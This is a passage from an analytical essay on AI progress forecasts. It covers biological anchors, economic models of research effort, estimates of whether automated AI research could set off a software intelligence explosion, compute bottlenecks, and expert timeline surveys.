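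The rate of algorithmic progress she assumed now looks much too slow. It amounts to efficiency growing 26% to 41% a year, whereas most measurements since then show it at least doubling each year. The table shows how much this matters, using her assumptions about price and spending in both columns.

| Compute required with 2020 methods | Affordable if efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | Affordable if efficiency triples every year |
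|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2032 | 2026 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 2040 | 2030 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2050 | 2034 |

The third column is probably too optimistic because much of the measured efficiency gain depends on scale and may not apply to a requirement stated in terms of 2020 methods. Still, a model that got the hardware nearly right could be wrong by ten years or more because of one assumption about research.

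The anchors themselves are harder to test, since nobody will know which one is right until transformative AI arrives. So far, the evidence counts mainly against the simplest form of the lifetime anchor, because developers have passed 10^24 FLOP many times over. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative he had found. He also agreed with most of the criticisms of it, and in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he recommended using the method to set rough limits on the date. That seems the right use, since the method's requirements range from a lifetime of learning to the whole of evolution, which is too wide a range to identify a particular decade.

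### Why steady progress takes growing effort

Cotra's model took the rate of algorithmic progress as given. Economists have a standard model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, of how that rate depends on research effort:

growth rate of technology = d · L^λ · A^(−β).

L is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and d is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises.

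Suppose L stays the same. As A rises, A^(−β) shrinks and the growth rate falls. Technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. For growth to remain steady, the increase in L^λ has to cancel the decrease in A^(−β), which requires

growth of L = (β/λ) × growth of A.

Steady exponential progress therefore needs exponentially growing effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort grew roughly 6.7% a year and the number of transistors about 35% (both as continuous rates), so β/λ was about 0.19. This means each doubling of the number of transistors raised the research effort needed for the next one by about 14%, which compounded to the 18-fold increase over more than 20 doublings.

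Under this model, if the number of AI papers tracked research effort, it would have to grow by a constant percentage each year to keep progress steady, so such growth would not show that progress was speeding up. Slower growth in papers, such as the drop in arXiv's growth rate from about 44% a year to 18%, would predict slower progress later.

Papers are probably a poor measure of L, though. Suppose efficiency triples every year, a continuous rate of 1.10. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, a rate of 0.86, according to figures used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). If effort grew as fast as staff, each doubling of effort came with 1.3 doublings of efficiency. If effort grew only as fast as machine-learning papers on arXiv, at a rate of 0.17, each doubling came with more than six, and AI research would have even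 milder diminishing returns than chipmaking had in its best decades. More likely, much of the relevant effort takes place inside companies that publish little of it, and computing power for experiments also counts as effort.

A rising number of papers can therefore be evidence that more people are working on AI, which is one condition for continued progress. But it doesn't measure how fast the technology is improving, because the same growth in effort leads to slower progress when β is larger.

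### AI systems that do research

The need for ever more researchers would change if AI could do their work. With a fixed number of chips, a developer can run more copies of an AI researcher as its software becomes more efficient. If the copies did all the research, L would be proportional to A, and the equation would become

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds more research labor than the next improvement requires, and growth speeds up without any more chips or people. Economists write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Many writers call the result a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli lists several estimates of r, including his own:

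| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range is entirely above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what would follow if r were between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

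Tadepalli objects that this simple model treats quantity as a substitute for ability. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much research work a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks.

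For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth in research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. He gets 3.45, well above the threshold, when he counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software.

He then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Explosions occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

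The capability estimate is probably less reliable than it looks. In Tadepalli's calibration, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human research work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest results suggest, AI would automate about 95% of the work that remains today within a year. That is hard to believe when OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them in October. Much research also lacks the clear goals and checkable answers of the test tasks.

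### The dispute over scarce compute

An AI researcher also needs chips to test its ideas. Tadepalli's model leaves out this need by design, and it may be the strongest objection to a software explosion. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million automated researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would with the same number of chips.

The answer depends on how well labor can replace compute in research, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing better or smaller experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits effective research effort. The table shows how this effort changes when labor grows and compute does not, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

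| Increase in research labor | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.6× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 100× | 35× | 2.0× | 1× |
| 1,000× | 330× | 2.0× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during that period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

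Whitfill and Wu's second model counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models instead of measuring raw compute. Because the largest AI models grew quickly, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

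The data, 27 yearly observations, are too weak to decide between the models, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. As a result, training compute appears on both sides of the equation in the second model, which may largely explain why that model fits so well. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

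The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the change moves σ from above the threshold to below it.

The main question is whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, they can do a thousand of them with the compute for one full-size run. The second model still predicts a bottleneck if experiments grow in proportion to the largest models. Chan and colleagues think automated researchers might find better ways to extrapolate from small runs. Developers have had mixed results so far, since many changes that improve small models don't improve large ones.

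Chan and colleagues name two further obstacles for which there is little evidence. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, although models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts once these have been checked. Large training runs also take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them.

### How strong the feedback is now

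Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop without first settling how compute and labor combine. They multiply three quantities:

1. The gain in algorithmic efficiency from more research effort.
2. The gain in model capability from more efficient algorithms.
3. The gain in research effort from more capable models.

Progress can keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first, how much efficiency rises with research effort, is estimated at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second, how much the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises with training compute, is estimated at 6.5. The third, how much research productivity rises with the ECI, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

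To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one well-known experiment found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably much too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

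The conclusion depends on the rate of efficiency progress, as Tadepalli's does. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that compute as research effort would lower the measured return to research and raise the threshold again.

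Weaker feedback can still speed up progress, but companies then need more chips, staff or money to keep the pace rising. So far they have had more of all three, and part of the money comes from selling AI, which is another feedback loop.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on AI's role in its research. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic sorts the work into 378 categories and weights each by the staff time spent on it, but it has not published the list of categories or the individual ratings.

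These shares don't directly measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). AI also helps with the other 74%, but people still have to check its output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

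In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but METR's November assessment found a rough doubling. Globaia notes in its summary that METR's figure is higher than one Anthropic had published mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Even if the pace did double, much of the gain may come from faster growth in spending, as Naam argues. In the research equation, hiring more people and buying more chips raises L and speeds up growth whether or not AI does any of the research. To measure the feedback, analysts would have to subtract the effect of this spending, but the companies don't publish the data needed to do this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult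 to detect or rule out in advance.

An explosion in AI research would not automatically transform the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make AI useful elsewhere. A system could become extremely good at making training cheaper while improving only slowly at nursing, management or law. Progress can also come in spurts. If a program runs at 50% of a chip's rated speed, AI can double its speed once, and further gains then have to come from elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

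### Surveys and forecasts

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of one input, such as research effort or the fall in the price of computing. Respondents judged that all the inputs had contributed substantially. Their estimates are opinions that can't be tested. The estimates also can't be added together, because cheaper computing contributes less without researchers to use it, and vice versa.

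Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level differ by decades. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence emerges in 2027. The scenario was not a median forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead in April 2026, puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

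The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median expert estimate of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100, the experts' figures suggest only about a 40% chance by 2050.

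Some people close to the leading companies expect much faster change. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

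Different estimates of the capability trend explain little of this gap. The time horizon must double between five and six times to go from tasks of one work week to tasks of one work year. That would take about two years at 4.25 months per doubling, or about three at METR's slower long-run rate of 196 days. At either rate, the time horizon would reach a work year before 2030, about two decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's median.

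The forecasts differ in large part because they are about different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do all of Anthropic's research would not meet that standard if it were a mediocre negotiator or teacher. *AI 2027* requires AI to master AI research first, and assumes the resulting intelligence explosion will quickly produce most other abilities. Someone who expects narrow capabilities to improve much faster than broad ones could accept the first half of that scenario and still agree with the 2050 median.

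Forecasters also disagree about whether test results carry over to real work. The institute has said that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Naam found a more than thirtyfold gap between benchmark horizons and results on companies' own tasks, which is evidence against that view.

The two views also differ on whether slower growth in compute will slow AI progress. Growth in spending on chips will probably slow within a few years, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect this to delay longer time horizons. In the fast forecasts, AI takes over research before that slowdown begins, so software progress no longer depends on buying more chips. If AI takes over even a few years later than forecast, AI research will still depend mostly on people when compute growth slows, and progress will probably slow too.
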